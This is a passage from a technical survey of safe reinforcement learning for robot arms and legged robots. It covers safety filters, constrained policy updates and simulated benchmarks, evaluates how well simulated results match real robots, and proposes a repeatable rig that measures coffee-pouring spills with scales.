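In 2022 a Google team applied the idea to a four-legged robot in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Legged Locomotion*. The recovery policy takes over when the robot is close to falling and gives control back once a simplified model of the robot predicts no further danger. The robot practised on hardware and fell fewer than five times in 115 minutes. This version needs no data from past falls, but an engineer has to supply the model and a working recovery policy.

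Shithil and Liu's *SEVI* is a recent related method that learns a recovery behaviour from recordings. It made unsafe events much rarer, but those that remained would still be too many for a robot handling hot coffee.

### Does overriding the policy cost performance?

A recovery policy with a rule for when it takes over is one kind of safety filter. Researchers have often assumed that such overrides slow learning and worsen the final policy. Some policies also reportedly kept proposing the same unsafe action while the filter kept replacing it, which made the robot jerk back and forth. With a full mug, the jerking alone could cause a spill.

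Nguyen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* that a good enough filter does not reduce final performance. They start from the set of failure states, such as the arm touching the table, and define $\Omega^*$ as the largest set of states from which the robot can avoid failure forever. An arm a centimetre from the table is already outside $\Omega^*$ if it is moving too fast to stop.

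A perfect filter leaves an action alone if every possible result stays inside $\Omega^*$, and otherwise substitutes an action that does stay inside. The robot then learns with the filter as part of its environment and receives the reward for the action it actually carried out. Under these conditions,

$$\max_{\pi}\,V^{\pi}_{\text{filtered}}(s)=\max_{\pi\ \text{safe}}\,V^{\pi}(s)\qquad\text{for every } s\in\Omega^*,$$

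where $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ from state $s$.

Any policy that runs through the filter behaves like some safe policy, so the best filtered policy can't earn a higher return than the best safe one. The filter also never changes the actions of a policy that is already safe, so the best safe policy earns the same return with or without it. The highest return is therefore the same for filtered policies as for safe ones. An algorithm that reliably converges on ordinary problems of this type will also converge on the filtered problem.

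The theorem's comparison is with the best policy that never fails. If the quickest pour always carries some risk of collision, a filtered arm will still be slower than an unrestricted one. The theorem also covers only final performance, so learning could take longer with the filter.

The assumptions are hard for a real robot to meet. The filter has to use the exact $\Omega^*$, since a filter with a cautious margin may block the best safe policy. Every episode has to start inside $\Omega^*$. The robot's dynamics can't change over time, which rules out worn joints and the holes that the Open Ant wore in its feet. Failure must also be avoidable with certainty. Someone may bump the table and cause a spill, so $\Omega^*$ is empty for spills and the theorem doesn't apply. The theorem suits collisions with fixed objects much better.

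Engineers can compute a safety filter almost exactly for systems with up to about six continuous state variables. Larger systems require approximations. Oh and colleagues tested two of these on a simulated car that had to reach a goal or circle a track without hitting anything. Both use a learned fallback policy that steers away from danger. The value-based filter uses a neural network to predict whether the next state is safe. The rollout-based filter simulates the proposed action followed by the fallback policy, and accepts the action only if the car comes to a safe stop within a fixed time.

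The rollout-based filter had no violations in five training runs on either task. The value-based filter had some, but fewer than ordinary SAC or CPO, an older algorithm that works with a budget for expected cost. Its violations occurred because the network's estimates contain errors. Final returns with the filters were at least as good as without them. On the circling task, the car with the rollout-based filter learned faster and reached a higher final return, probably because it spent less time on attempts that ended at the wall.

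All of this took place in simulation. A simulator can predict the car's motion with the same physics that determines the outcome, but a filter on a real arm has to rely on an imperfect model. The arm also has no obvious safe way to stop while holding the mug, because the coffee keeps moving after the arm stops.

The filter must also stay on after training. If the filter replaces every dangerous action during training, the policy never learns what those actions lead to and may keep choosing them. A deployability test therefore has to cover the policy and filter together, and it must be repeated after any change to the filter.

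### An action space that shrinks near obstacles

A filter that either accepts or replaces an action can switch abruptly between the two. ATACOM, short for "acting on the tangent space of the constraint manifold", changes actions gradually. *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Dynamic High-Dimensional Robotic Tasks* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) extended ATACOM to arms and wheeled robots that work near moving people.

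The method adds a slack variable $\mu$ to each constraint $k(s)\le 0$, so that $k(s)+\mu=0$. For a constraint that keeps the robot out of a wall, $\mu$ is the robot's remaining distance to the wall. The allowed combinations of state and slack form a surface, and the policy can only choose directions along it. This leaves motion parallel to the wall unchanged and reduces motion towards it as the robot gets closer.

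For an arm that heads straight for a fixed wall at distance $d$, the projection works out to

$$v_{\text{actual}}=\frac{\alpha^2}{1+\alpha^2}\,v_{\text{commanded}},\qquad \alpha=e^{\beta d}-1,$$

where the engineer chooses $\beta$. With $\beta=20$ per metre, the arm moves at 98 per cent of the commanded speed at 10 cm, 75 per cent at 5 cm, 30 per cent at 2.5 cm and 1 per cent at 5 mm. In the ideal case it never reaches the wall, whatever the policy commands. An untrained policy gets the same protection as a trained one.

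Before ATACOM can run, an engineer has to write each constraint as a smooth function and supply equations for how actions move the robot. The method also needs the position and velocity of every moving obstacle. For complicated shapes such as a shelf or a person, Liu and colleagues trained a neural network in advance to estimate the distance to the surface. They checked nine points along the robot's arm, and the shelf task had 34 constraints, including joint limits and self-collisions.

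Researchers trained a policy in simulation to deliver a cup while a person moved about at the same table. It averaged 9.2 collisions over two million training steps. At 30 commands per second, the rate in their shelf task, that is about one collision every two hours of motion. The safety guarantee therefore did not fully hold even in simulation, though the count is very low for a policy that started with no training.

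The physical robot, a wheeled TIAGo++ with two arms, only ran policies that had finished training. It hit nothing in 25 trials at a bookcase and 25 beside a person looking at a phone. It delivered the cup without spilling in 24 of the 25 trials with a person. But the cup held granulated sugar, which can sit in a steep heap and doesn't slosh, so the result is weak evidence that the robot could carry coffee without spilling. The robot also relied on a motion-capture system to locate the person, and few cafés have one.

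Liu and colleagues didn't train on the robot because it would take too long, someone would have to reset the scene after every episode, and random exploration may strain the motors. *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Magliano, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that ATACOM has since been used to fine-tune a policy on a real air-hockey robot. Fine-tuning starts from a policy that already works, which avoids much of the wild early exploration.

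Magliano and colleagues also identify a flaw in the original method, which shrinks motion away from a constraint as much as motion towards it. In the example above, an arm 5 mm from the wall that tries to retreat at 20 cm/s would move at only 2 mm/s, so it gets stuck near the wall. With many constraints, this can slow learning and produce an overly cautious policy. Their fix checks whether an action would bring the robot closer to each constraint and switches off those it would move away from. The safety guarantee stays the same if the model is exact. They tested the fix only in simulation.

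### Safe demonstrations without a safe policy

Many robots now start from a large pretrained model instead of an untrained network. Developers train these models mostly to imitate recordings in which people or controllers behaved safely, so one might hope that the models learn safe behaviour too.

Tölle, Gruner and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models*, tested this on a physical air-hockey robot. They fine-tuned Octo, a general-purpose robot policy, on recordings of an expert controller that hit the puck without breaking any constraints. The robot had to keep its mallet on the table surface, avoid pushing the arm into the table and stay within its joint limits. They then ran several versions of the policy saved at different points in fine-tuning, with and without an ATACOM layer that adjusted the joint velocities.

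Without the ATACOM layer, the policy broke the constraints heavily, and longer fine-tuning made the violations worse. With the layer, it stayed within the constraints at every stage and scored more often. The expert had not used ATACOM, so the layer worked with a policy that had never trained with it.

A likely cause is that small errors take the robot into positions the expert never visited. The recordings show only safe behaviour, so they offer no guidance there. A developer who starts training the coffee arm on clean recordings therefore still needs a separate safety mechanism.

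This was imitation learning, so it isn't evidence about learning by trial and error on hardware. Tölle and colleagues plot the largest violation in each run but don't say in the text how many violations occurred. The layer protects only against hazards that someone has written down, and Tölle and colleagues acknowledge that listing these for every new scene is hard work.

### Rough practice in simulation, then an hour on the robot

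*SLAC* needs much less knowledge of the real scene. It uses a crude simulator to teach the robot a set of gentle movements, and a second policy then learns on the real robot which movement to use when.

In the first stage, the simulated scene contains little more than the robot and a table or whiteboard, and takes under 20 minutes to build. There is no task yet. The robot earns reward for movements that have clearly different effects on separate parts of the scene, such as where its base stands or where its camera points. The safety penalties come on top, with these weights:

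$$r_{\text{safe}}=-0.01\lVert a\rVert^2-0.1\lVert a-a_{\text{prev}}\rVert^2-0.2\,\mathbb{1}[\text{collision}]-0.05\,\mathbb{1}[\text{excessive force}],$$

where $a$ is the current action and $a_{\text{prev}}$ the previous one. The result is a decoder that turns a short code into 50 motor commands, or five seconds of movement.

In the second stage, the decoder stays fixed. A new policy uses images from the robot's camera to pick codes one at a time, so 50 minutes of practice involve only 600 decisions. The robot is unlikely to thrash even when the policy picks codes at random, because the decoded movements are already fairly smooth.

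A TIAGo robot with two arms and a moving base learned the final tasks on hardware. Each cell gives the number of safety violations during 50 minutes of training, followed by the number of successes in ten test runs afterwards. SERL learns from scratch on the robot, while RLPD continues learning on the robot with experience from a simulator.

| Task | SLAC | SERL | RLPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wipe a whiteboard | 1 / 9 | 8 / 0 | 34 / 4 |
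| Wipe it with an obstacle in the way | 4 / 8 | 22 / 0 | 37 / 2 |
| Push rubbish onto a tray | 0 / 9 | 6 / 0 | 26 / 3 |
| Sweep rubbish into a bag | 0 / 7 | 9 / 0 | 33 / 0 |

Across the four tasks, SLAC had 5 violations in 200 minutes, SERL had 45 and RLPD had 130. This is the strongest hardware result among these methods because it combines training on a real robot, counted violations and a comparison on the same machine. RLPD's total also shows that simulated experience does not always make later training on a robot safe.

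Four of SLAC's five violations happened in the task with the obstacle. The simulated whiteboard scene had no such obstacle, so the decoder had never learned to keep clear of it. Five violations are too few to prove that this was the cause, but the explanation fits the method's main weakness. The penalties encourage careful movement in the simulated scenes, but they don't set a limit, and nothing blocks a dangerous movement on the real robot.

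The paper also doesn't specify what counted as a violation, so a light brush against the board and a hard knock might both add one to the total.

The five-second movements could be a problem for pouring. A quick human pour takes less time than that, so an arm that commits to one code at a time might be unable to react as the cup fills. Shorter movements would solve this, but they require more decisions, and *SLAC* reports that the robot learned much more slowly when the policy chose a new code at every control step.

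### Limiting each change to the policy

Mestres and colleagues used robust safe gradient flow for their humanoid and drone. This method controls how the policy changes from one update to the next, rather than checking individual actions.

Let $\theta$ stand for the policy's weights, $V_0(\theta)$ for the objective to be minimized (here the negative of the expected reward) and $V_1(\theta)$ for the constraint, which holds when $V_1\le0$. Ordinary training moves the weights along $-\nabla V_0$, the direction that improves reward fastest. This method picks the direction $\xi$ closest to that one which also satisfies

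$$\alpha V_1(\theta)+\nabla V_1(\theta)^{\top}\xi+\frac{\beta}{2}\lVert\xi\rVert^2\le 0,$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are positive settings. With a small enough step size $h$, the constraint after the update is at most $(1-\alpha h)V_1(\theta)$. Each update can thus use up only a fraction of the remaining room.

Suppose the limit is spills in 5 per cent of pours, the current policy spills in 1 per cent, and $\alpha h=0.1$. Then $V_1$ is −0.04 and can rise to at most −0.036, so the next policy spills in at most 1.4 per cent of pours and the one after that in at most 1.8 per cent. The rate can approach 5 per cent but never exceed it.

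That calculation assumes that $V_1$ and its gradient are known exactly, but a real robot must estimate them from trials. Mestres and colleagues prove that, with these estimates, a policy that starts safe stays within some margin of the limit with high probability. The margin depends on the number of trials per update and on any systematic error in the estimates. If the first policy is unsafe, the excess over the limit shrinks over time, so violations continue for a while.

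Even a small network requires a very large number of trials. Suppose it has 100,000 weights, estimates lie between −1 and 1, and the permitted sampling error is 0.05, with 95 per cent confidence over 1,000 updates. Their formula then requires about 9,000 pours per update to estimate the constraint and 1.8 billion to estimate its gradient. With that many pours, the permitted error is still as large as the 5 per cent limit.

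Mestres and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments don't meet this condition or the one on step size, and that the practical version uses estimates whose systematic errors they can't bound tightly. The good results are therefore empirical. In simulation, the humanoid learned to walk with far fewer violations than with ordinary PPO and ended with a similar reward. On the squatting task, the method was safer than both CPO and the Lagrangian version of PPO, and earned more reward than CPO.

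The policies were trained entirely in simulation, with random pushes, friction and sensor errors to prepare them for the real world. They then ran without further training on a Unitree G1 humanoid and a small Crazyflie drone. The drone dodged approaching obstacles and stayed inside its arena, but the main text doesn't report the number of flights or violations. The experiment is good evidence that a constrained policy can transfer from simulation to a real robot, but it didn't test whether a humanoid could safely learn this way from its own falls.

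### Testing a policy against several possible worlds

In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) let a real robot learn with a model of its own dynamics. The model is uncertain, so their algorithm draws many versions of it that all fit the data. Before each episode, it looks for the policy with the highest predicted reward whose expected cost stays below the limit in every version. More data rules out more versions, which gradually gives the robot more freedom.

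A robot that only maximizes reward may never collect the data it needs, so the algorithm requires each episode to visit states where the model is uncertain enough. If the most rewarding safe policy already visits such states, the requirement changes nothing. Otherwise, the robot gives up some reward to learn more. Exploration ends once no safe policy meets the requirement.

The robot needs to start with at least one policy that is safe under every plausible version of the model. The mathematical guarantee also depends on drawing enough versions that one is close to the truth, and the number needed grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With the other two terms in the formula set to a middling value of 1 and 95 per cent confidence, six state variables require about 24,000 versions and twelve require almost 200 million. Vignola and colleagues found that far fewer were enough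 in practice.

They trained a real remote-controlled race car to drive around a stack of tyres to a goal, with 60 commands per second. The car began with a dataset of earlier real drives and used a small group of neural networks in place of the model in the proofs. The cost was the kinetic energy the car lost in collisions. Over three training runs, the car improved on its starting policy and kept the cost within the limit throughout. A version that used only the networks' average prediction had higher costs.

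Energy is a sensible measure of how hard the car hit something, but it doesn't show how often collisions happened. The same total cost could come from one crash or several light touches, and the main text gives no collision count.

Two earlier methods from the same circle of researchers approach the problem differently. *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2025) only explores in its first episodes, then pursues reward. *Safe exploration via policy priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) gives a bonus for visiting uncertain states and adds a pessimistic penalty to the predicted cost. Vignola and colleagues argue that such bonuses are hard to tune. On a simulated pendulum, their own method reached a good policy sooner than ActSafe, whether ActSafe began with three or five episodes of pure exploration. This was one simple task, so the result doesn't show which approach is better on a robot.

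### Comparing what the methods need and what they have shown

| Method | Needed beforehand | Where it learned | Violations in training | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's recovery policy | Simplified robot model, working recovery controller | Real robot | Fewer than 5 falls in 115 minutes | Legged walking and balancing |
| SEVI | 50 demonstrations, 200 recovery recordings | Real robot | 15 unsafe events in 3 hours | Plugging in a USB connector |
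| Rollout-based safety filter | Simulator, fallback policy, known safe stop | Simulation | 0 in both tasks | Driving a simulated car |
| ATACOM | Constraint functions, robot equations, obstacle positions | Simulation | 9.2 collisions in 2 million steps | Delivering a cup beside a person |
| SLAC | Crude simulated scene, safety penalties | Simulation, then real robot | 5 on the robot in 200 minutes | Wiping and sweeping |
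| Robust safe gradient flow | Simulator, constraint signal | Simulation | Fewer than PPO | Humanoid motion, drone flight |
| Sampling-based safe learning | Earlier driving data, safe starting policy | Real robot | Cost within the limit, no count in the main text | Driving around an obstacle |

On hardware, SLAC had one violation every 40 minutes, less than a third of SEVI's rate, and the legged robot's falls were at least 23 minutes apart on average. We can't rank the methods by these figures, because a fall, a forceful contact with a socket and an undefined violation at a whiteboard are different events, and some tasks go wrong more easily than others. Comparisons on the same robot are more useful. SLAC had a ninth as many violations as SERL, and SEVI had about a quarter as many as the unprotected arm.

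The methods with the strongest guarantees also have the least evidence from real training. ATACOM and the perfect filter can in theory prevent every violation, but only with an accurate model and reliable sensing. SLAC works with a scene that someone built in 20 minutes, but offers no guarantee. An engineer who can measure the robot's surroundings precisely should probably choose a method with a guarantee, at least for hazards that could injure someone.

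For the coffee arm, this suggests separate mechanisms for collisions and spills. The table and the cup don't move and the arm's equations are well known, so an ATACOM layer could limit collisions from the first episode. Spills are harder to limit because the mug has no sensor for the moving liquid. The pendulum model could estimate the liquid's motion, and the same layer might then be able to constrain the swing's angle and speed together. None of these experiments has tried that, and only the sugar experiment used a filled cup.

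## How testbeds are designed

A testbed consists of the robot, objects, sensors, simulator and rules used to run a test. Its design limits what the test can find. For example, one robot carried a cup of granulated sugar past a person. Because the cup held no liquid, the robot could not have failed by sloshing, however roughly it moved. A designer has to pick a robot and a task, decide what counts as a hazard, find a way to detect violations and plan how to reset the scene.

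Simulation makes most of this easier. In a simulator, the position of every object is known, resets are instant and there is nothing to clean up. Most shared testbeds for safe reinforcement learning are therefore software, and each new one has been introduced with the argument that earlier ones lacked something.

### The older simulated suites

Ray and colleagues released Safety Gym in 2019 so that researchers could compare methods in the same environments. A simulated robot moves across a flat floor, and every step returns a reward and a separate cost. The software rearranges the objects for each episode, which stops a policy from memorizing one safe route. Some hazards are solid, such as pillars and vases, while others are circles on the floor that the robot can drive through as the cost adds up. On a real table, the closest equivalent to these circles is a no-go zone, such as the air above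 someone's laptop.

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *GUARD*, criticize Safety Gym for having no robot arm and for its crude contact physics, in which objects don't bounce off each other. They argue that a benchmark needs variety, because a method's performance depends on the robot, the task and the type of hazard. Their suite has eight kinds of robot, including a drone and arms with three and six joints, and 72 ready-made tests. In pushing tasks, the robot pushes a ball instead of a box, because a ball can roll away. Some hazards, called ghosts, creep towards the robot.

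Their results support the argument for variety. On the arms, Lagrangian methods struggled to earn reward, while methods that correct each action before the robot carries it out did well on both reward and safety. On legged robots, the Lagrangian methods were the safest, and the correcting methods had trouble learning to be safe at all. An engineer who relied on tests with legged robots could easily choose the wrong method for a pouring arm. Zhao and colleagues also set the permitted cost to zero and found that Lagrangian methods and CPO rarely met that limit.

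Yuan, Hall and colleagues designed safe-control-gym (2022) so that control engineers and learning researchers could test their methods on the same problems. The two groups had rarely done so, because control engineers usually start from equations for the robot, while learning researchers only need a simulator that returns observations and rewards. Safe-control-gym supplies both. Its systems are very simple, a cart that balances a pole and a small drone that moves in one or two dimensions. But a pouring test should also compare learning methods with control methods. The pendulum planner of Cabral Muchacho and colleagues carried wine without any training, and a test that admits only learning methods can't show whether the benefits of learning justify the spills.

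### A suite with the safety built in

*Human-Robot Gym* (Thumm, Trost and Althoff, 2024) simulates robot arms working beside a moving person on eight tasks, such as handing over an object or lifting a board together. The suite includes a safety shield, so researchers can study collaboration without designing their own.

A policy's action can last 200 milliseconds, which is a long time next to a moving hand. A shield that checked only once per action would have to be very restrictive. The suite therefore repeats the check inside each action, 25 times in the experiments, or about every 8 milliseconds for an action of that length. Each time, the shield does the following:

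1. It plans a path that brings the robot to a complete stop.
2. It puts one short step of the policy's intended motion in front of that path.
3. It calculates everywhere the robot and the person's body could be in the meantime.
4. It lets the robot take the step if the two can't collide. Otherwise the robot follows the last stopping path that passed the check.

In a handover the robot has to touch the person, so a second mode slows it to 5 millimetres per second before any contact.

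With a shield in place, the suite compares how well methods work under the same protection. This is the right comparison if the real robot will also use the shield, but it can't show which method would be safest without one. The person's movements come from 8 to 15 recordings per task. The person can wait for the robot to finish a step but never flinches or reaches for something unexpected.

For the arm with the mug, stopping is the bigger problem, since hard braking can spill the coffee. A shield for liquids would have to plan a stopping path that keeps the coffee in the mug, and testing it would require a task with a liquid, which none of the suite's eight tasks includes.

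### Faster simulation and the CRAX results

The most recent argument is about speed. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) runs both the simulator and the training on a graphics processor. On three tasks, it reached between 340,000 and about a million simulated steps per second. Safety-Gymnasium, the widely used successor to Safety Gym, peaked at 3,000 to 20,000 on the same tasks, so CRAX was 25 to 180 times as fast.

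Researchers can use that speed to repeat training runs. Training the same method twice with different random seeds can produce very different policies. The 95 per cent confidence interval on the final score extended about 90 per cent of the mean in either direction with two seeds and 22 per cent with five, and more seeds narrowed it only slowly. Tomilin and colleagues used ten seeds. Their whole evaluation took two weeks on one processor, and they estimate that it would have taken almost a year in Safety-Gymnasium.

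One study compared seven safe learning methods and plain PPO on eight tasks, each at three levels of difficulty. A method wins one of these 24 settings if it earns the highest reward among the methods that stay within the cost limit.

| Method | How it treats the cost | Settings won | Settings within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| P3O | Raises a penalty while the policy exceeds the limit | 8 | 71% |
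| FOCOPS | Restricts each policy update and its expected cost | 6 | 83% |
| CRPO | Lowers the cost when it is too high, otherwise raises reward | 3 | 58% |
| PPOLag | Adjusts a Lagrange multiplier | 2 | 96% |
| PPO | Ignores the cost | 2 | 12% |
| PPOPID | Adjusts the multiplier with a more responsive controller | 1 | 79% |
| PPOCost | Subtracts the cost from the reward | 1 | 50% |
| PPOSauté | Shows the policy how much of its cost budget is left | 1 | 25% |

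No method was best at everything. P3O won most often but broke the limit in more than a quarter of the settings, and the Lagrangian method almost always kept to the limit but seldom earned much reward.

PPO's two wins reveal a weakness in the testbed. PPO does not account for cost, yet it stayed within the limit in three settings and earned the most reward in two of them. The limit was too loose to constrain the methods in those settings, so the results there measured only task performance. A designer can avoid this by running an unconstrained method first and tightening any limit it already meets.

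The ranking of methods also depends on tuning. When Tomilin and colleagues lowered a PPO setting unrelated to safety from 0.3 to 0.1 in a block-pushing task, the rewards of three methods rose from around 30 to about 81, which put them ahead of FOCOPS.

These results are of limited use for the coffee arm. Each training run took 500 million steps, which would take 19 months on a real arm that acts ten times a second, so the comparison applies to policies that learn in simulation. The only arm in the suite has two joints, moves in a plane and reaches for targets. On five of the eight tasks, no method learned anything useful from camera images. In the pushing task, only the robot's own contact with a hazard counts as unsafe, and the block it pushes can pass through hazards freely. The mug task needs the opposite rule, because most of the risk comes from what the arm carries.

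### Robots that survive their own mistakes

On hardware, the designer also has to keep the robot working. Ahn, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *ROBEL*, argued that robots for learning research should be cheap, sturdy and easy to repair. They designed a three-fingered hand and a four-legged walker from modular parts. By publication, the robots had logged more than 14,000 hours of training, and copies at different institutions had reproduced the results. The Open Ant, on which a leg can be repaired in ten minutes, follows the same approach.

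A sturdy robot can withstand mistakes, but this can also make them harder to notice. If an arm survives every knock against the table, an experimenter who counts only breakages will find none, even though the same policy could wreck a more delicate arm. Force measurements are therefore even more necessary on a cheap, sturdy rig than on an expensive one. Cheap joints may also have some play in them, which matters little for walking but a good deal for carrying a full mug.

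Using a common robot makes it easier for others to repeat a test. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026) surveyed 113 methods for robot hands and found that almost all the experiments used one of four hands. Eight other hands that laboratories could buy or build appeared in none of the experiments. This concentration is risky because nobody knows how well the methods would work on other hardware.

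Using the same robot hasn't made results comparable, because laboratories also need to share the rules for measuring them. Of the 113 papers, 98 state what counted as success, and no two use the same definition. One counts a grasp as successful if the object stays 10 centimetres above the table for 20 seconds, another if it stays up for half a second. Similarly, two laboratories with identical arms and mugs could get spill rates that can't be compared if only one ignores drops.

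### A pouring test with the cap on

In *PACT*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained existing robot policies to respect safety constraints and tested them on four real tasks, including pouring water from a bottle into a cup. They left the cap on the bottle. Pouring real water would have meant refilling the bottle and cleaning up spills, which takes time and makes each trial slightly different.

In place of a constraint against spilling, they used one on the bottle's position:

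$$c=\lVert(I-zz^{\top})\,l\rVert^2+\lambda\,(z^{\top}l-h)^2 .$$

Here $l$ is the vector from a point on the cup to the mouth of the bottle, and $z$ is the direction of the cup's axis. The first term grows with the bottle's sideways distance from that axis. The second term grows as the bottle's height above the cup moves away from the desired height $h$, and $\lambda$ is its weight.

The substitute test keeps the cap on the bottle but preserves much of the original task. The bottle starts anywhere in a 25-centimetre square, and the robot has to grip it without knocking it over, lift it, tilt it by more than 60 degrees and line it up with the cup. A policy that can't do this with the cap on isn't ready to be tested with the cap off. The test is quick to reset and doesn't spill any liquid.

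Without liquid, the test can't detect water sloshing over the rim on the way, flowing on while the bottle tilts back, or overflowing the cup. The timing of the tilt also doesn't affect the score. A full mug like the one in the earlier example starts to pour at 14 degrees, so an arm that tilts it too early could spill much of the water onto the table. In the test without liquid, the same motion could still get full marks if the mug was at 60 degrees when it reached the cup.

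The cost is lowest when the mouth of the bottle is exactly on the cup's axis. But a quick pour from that position can miss the cup, because the stream lands further out the faster it leaves the bottle.

The scoring weakens the test further. People watched the 25 trials of each task and marked a trial as unsafe if the gripper poked an object, or if an object fell or toppled. Misalignment doesn't count as unsafe, so if a bottle tips beside the cup, the trial loses one of four points for task progress but is still marked safe. Wu and colleagues report that the safe rate improved by 36 per cent across the four tasks. That is evidence of more careful handling, but a café owner couldn't use it to judge the risk of spills. They acknowledge that their method mainly covers geometry and leaves fast dynamics for later.

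Xie and colleagues took a better approach, using a sealed watering pot for teaching and real water for the final test. A substitute is most useful early, when the arm makes most of its mistakes. The trials that support a decision to deploy should use real liquid.

### When a simulated pass predicts a real one

A simulated pour is also a substitute, and researchers check it by running the same policies in simulation and on the real robot. They usually summarize the agreement with a Pearson correlation, which is 1 when real scores rise in a straight line with simulated ones. As *SimFoundry* (2026) points out, the correlation doesn't directly show whether the simulator ranks the policies correctly, so many studies add the mean maximum rank violation. For each policy, this measure takes the largest gap in real-world score between it and any policy that the simulator ranked on the wrong side of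 it, then averages those gaps across policies. Swapping a good policy with a bad one therefore raises the result much more than swapping two nearly equal ones.

Some papers report very high correlations between simulated and real-world results. *RoboWorld* (2026) replaces real scenes with a neural network that generates what the robot would see, and its scores for eight policies have a 0.989 correlation with a real-world leaderboard. *WorldComposer* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.91 on three tasks. *PolaRiS* (2025) reports strong agreement across six pairs of real and simulated environments, with 20 real trials per policy in each.

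Independent comparisons can show weaker agreement between simulators and real robots. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) tested three existing simulators with five policies that follow written instructions, on nine tabletop tasks. The simulators' average rank correlations with the real robot were 0.40, 0.58 and 0.70. When the researchers changed the lighting and blurred the image, one simulator's ranking had no correlation with the real one. Part of the disagreement may be noise, since each policy had only five real trials per task and type of change. With only five policies to rank, a random order would also reach a correlation of 0.7 or more about 12 per cent of the time.

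The same study found that the simulators with the best rankings also made policies fail for the same reasons as in reality. On the real robot, unfamiliar objects hurt performance most, followed by a changed layout. Only the best simulator reproduced that order. A designer can check a simulated pour in the same way. If real spills come mostly from full mugs and hard braking, but simulated ones mostly from bad aim, the simulator is testing something else, even if the total number of spills matches.

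The best simulator's rank correlation rose from 0.70 to 0.88 when the policies were briefly trained in it before the test, but too much of this training can hide how a policy copes with new situations.

All these correlations concern task performance, whereas a deployability test checks whether violations stay below a limit. A small invented example shows the difference.

| Policy | Spill rate in simulation | Spill rate on the real arm |
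|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 6% |
| B | 2% | 11% |
| C | 3% | 16% |

The correlation is 1, with no ranking errors. But with a limit of 5 per cent, all three policies pass in simulation and fail on the arm.

A third measure, the mean bias error, detects this. *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025), a study of surgical robots, reports it as the average of simulated success minus real success. If success means a pour without a spill, the bias in the example is 9 percentage points. Errors in opposite directions can cancel out, so a designer should also look at each policy's gap.

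Simulators may well overestimate how well a policy performs. In *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026), policies scored slightly higher in the simulator than on the real robot from the same starting positions. The paper argues that this does little harm, because a policy that is much better in the simulator is probably better in reality too. That is fair for choosing between policies, but when a test sets a fixed limit on spills, even a slight bias can let a failing policy pass. The starting positions also came from the range on which the simulator was trained, so its scores probably matched the real robot's more closely than they would from other positions.

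Camera delay, motor limits and wear are likely causes of a gap between a pouring arm's simulated and real performance. A camera delay of 100 milliseconds is a third of a swing for the coffee in the example mug, so an arm that tries to steady the surface could push at the wrong moment and make the slosh worse. A simulated motor that reaches any speed instantly lets a policy brake later than a real motor would allow. Wear is harder to simulate because real joints change from month to month. Thumm and colleagues let users add noise and delay to every measurement, but this only helps if the noise and delay match those of the real sensors, which someone has to measure first.

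*RobotArena ∞* (2025) notes that building exact real copies of many simulated scenes is very difficult, and it could check its rankings on only one task, with three policies. A single pouring rig is easier because the rig exists first and the simulation only has to match it, as with the digital twin in Pour Coffee. A simulated pass deserves some trust if paired trials on that rig have counted spills and collisions, and if the simulated rate is below the limit by more than the largest gap between simulated and real rates in those trials. Otherwise, a simulated pass is mainly a reason to go ahead with real trials.

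### A repeatable pouring rig

Capping a bottle makes sense because it limits refilling, cleaning and uncontrolled variation, but a rig can reduce all three without a cap. For the mug task, the rig could use a plastic mug and room-temperature dyed water, which sloshes much like coffee but won't burn anyone.

The cup stands on a scale of its own, on a post that passes through a hole in a wide tray. The tray rests on a second scale. Water in the cup counts as poured and water in the tray as spilled, which settles the question that Pour Coffee left open. After each pour, the arm puts the mug down on a third scale. The masses should then add up:

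$$m_{\text{missing}}=m_{\text{start}}-m_{\text{mug}}-m_{\text{cup}}-m_{\text{tray}}\approx 0 .$$

Here $m_{\text{start}}$ is the mass of water in the mug at the beginning, and the other terms are the mass of water in each place at the end. If more than a gram or two is missing, water has landed outside the tray or a scale has drifted, and someone should check the trial before counting it.

A scale measures how much water spilled, but it is poor at timing spills because it takes a moment to settle and shakes when the arm knocks the table. A camera above a white tray can time spills of dyed water, but the arm or the mug may block its view, so the testbed needs both. The experimenters should also fix the smallest spill that counts, perhaps 1 gram, before the first trial.

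A pump should fill the mug by weight, because pouring by hand is too imprecise. In the example mug, 5 grams of water raises the level by a millimetre. Pouring in 15 grams too much leaves a gap of 7 millimetres below the rim instead of 10, and lowers the steady acceleration that brings the water to the rim from 2.5 to 1.7 m/s². A policy that accelerates gently enough for the intended level could then spill. Fixed levels of about 100, 175 and 300 grams would cover the mug from nearly empty to nearly full, and the rig should select among them at random.

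The same pump can drain the cup and the tray between trials. If each pour takes 10 seconds and each automatic reset takes 30 seconds, 300 pours take 3 hours and 20 minutes. Mopping and refilling by hand for three minutes after each pour would increase the total time for 300 pours to almost 16 hours.

A force sensor in the wrist should record every contact, using the same clock as the scales and the camera. The log has to record spills, knocks against the table and contact with people separately, so that later users can set a limit for each. A foam hand mounted on its own force sensor beside the arm's path lets experimenters test emergency stops without risking anyone's fingers. They can run the first tests with a lid on the mug and remove the lid once the arm stops in time.

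The log should also contain the speeds the policy commanded and the speeds the arm reached. The difference shows the delays and motor limits the digital twin has to reproduce. If the log includes the starting positions and fill levels, the twin can repeat every real trial from the same start.

Experimenters can check for wear by starting each session with a replay of one recorded motion that is just rough enough to spill a little. No policy controls this motion, so the spilled mass should be about the same every time. If it rises from 4 grams to 9, something in the arm, the gripper or the pump has changed, and the experimenters should find it before attributing any extra spills to a policy.

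## Measuring safety separately from task success

An experimenter can use the log from a pouring rig to judge, separately for each trial, whether the coffee got into the cup and whether the arm broke a safety constraint on the way. Each trial therefore has one of four possible outcomes, and the common measures differ in which of these they count.

| Outcome of the trial | Success rate | Violation rate | Safe success rate |
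|---|---|---|---|
| Done safely | Counts | – | Counts |
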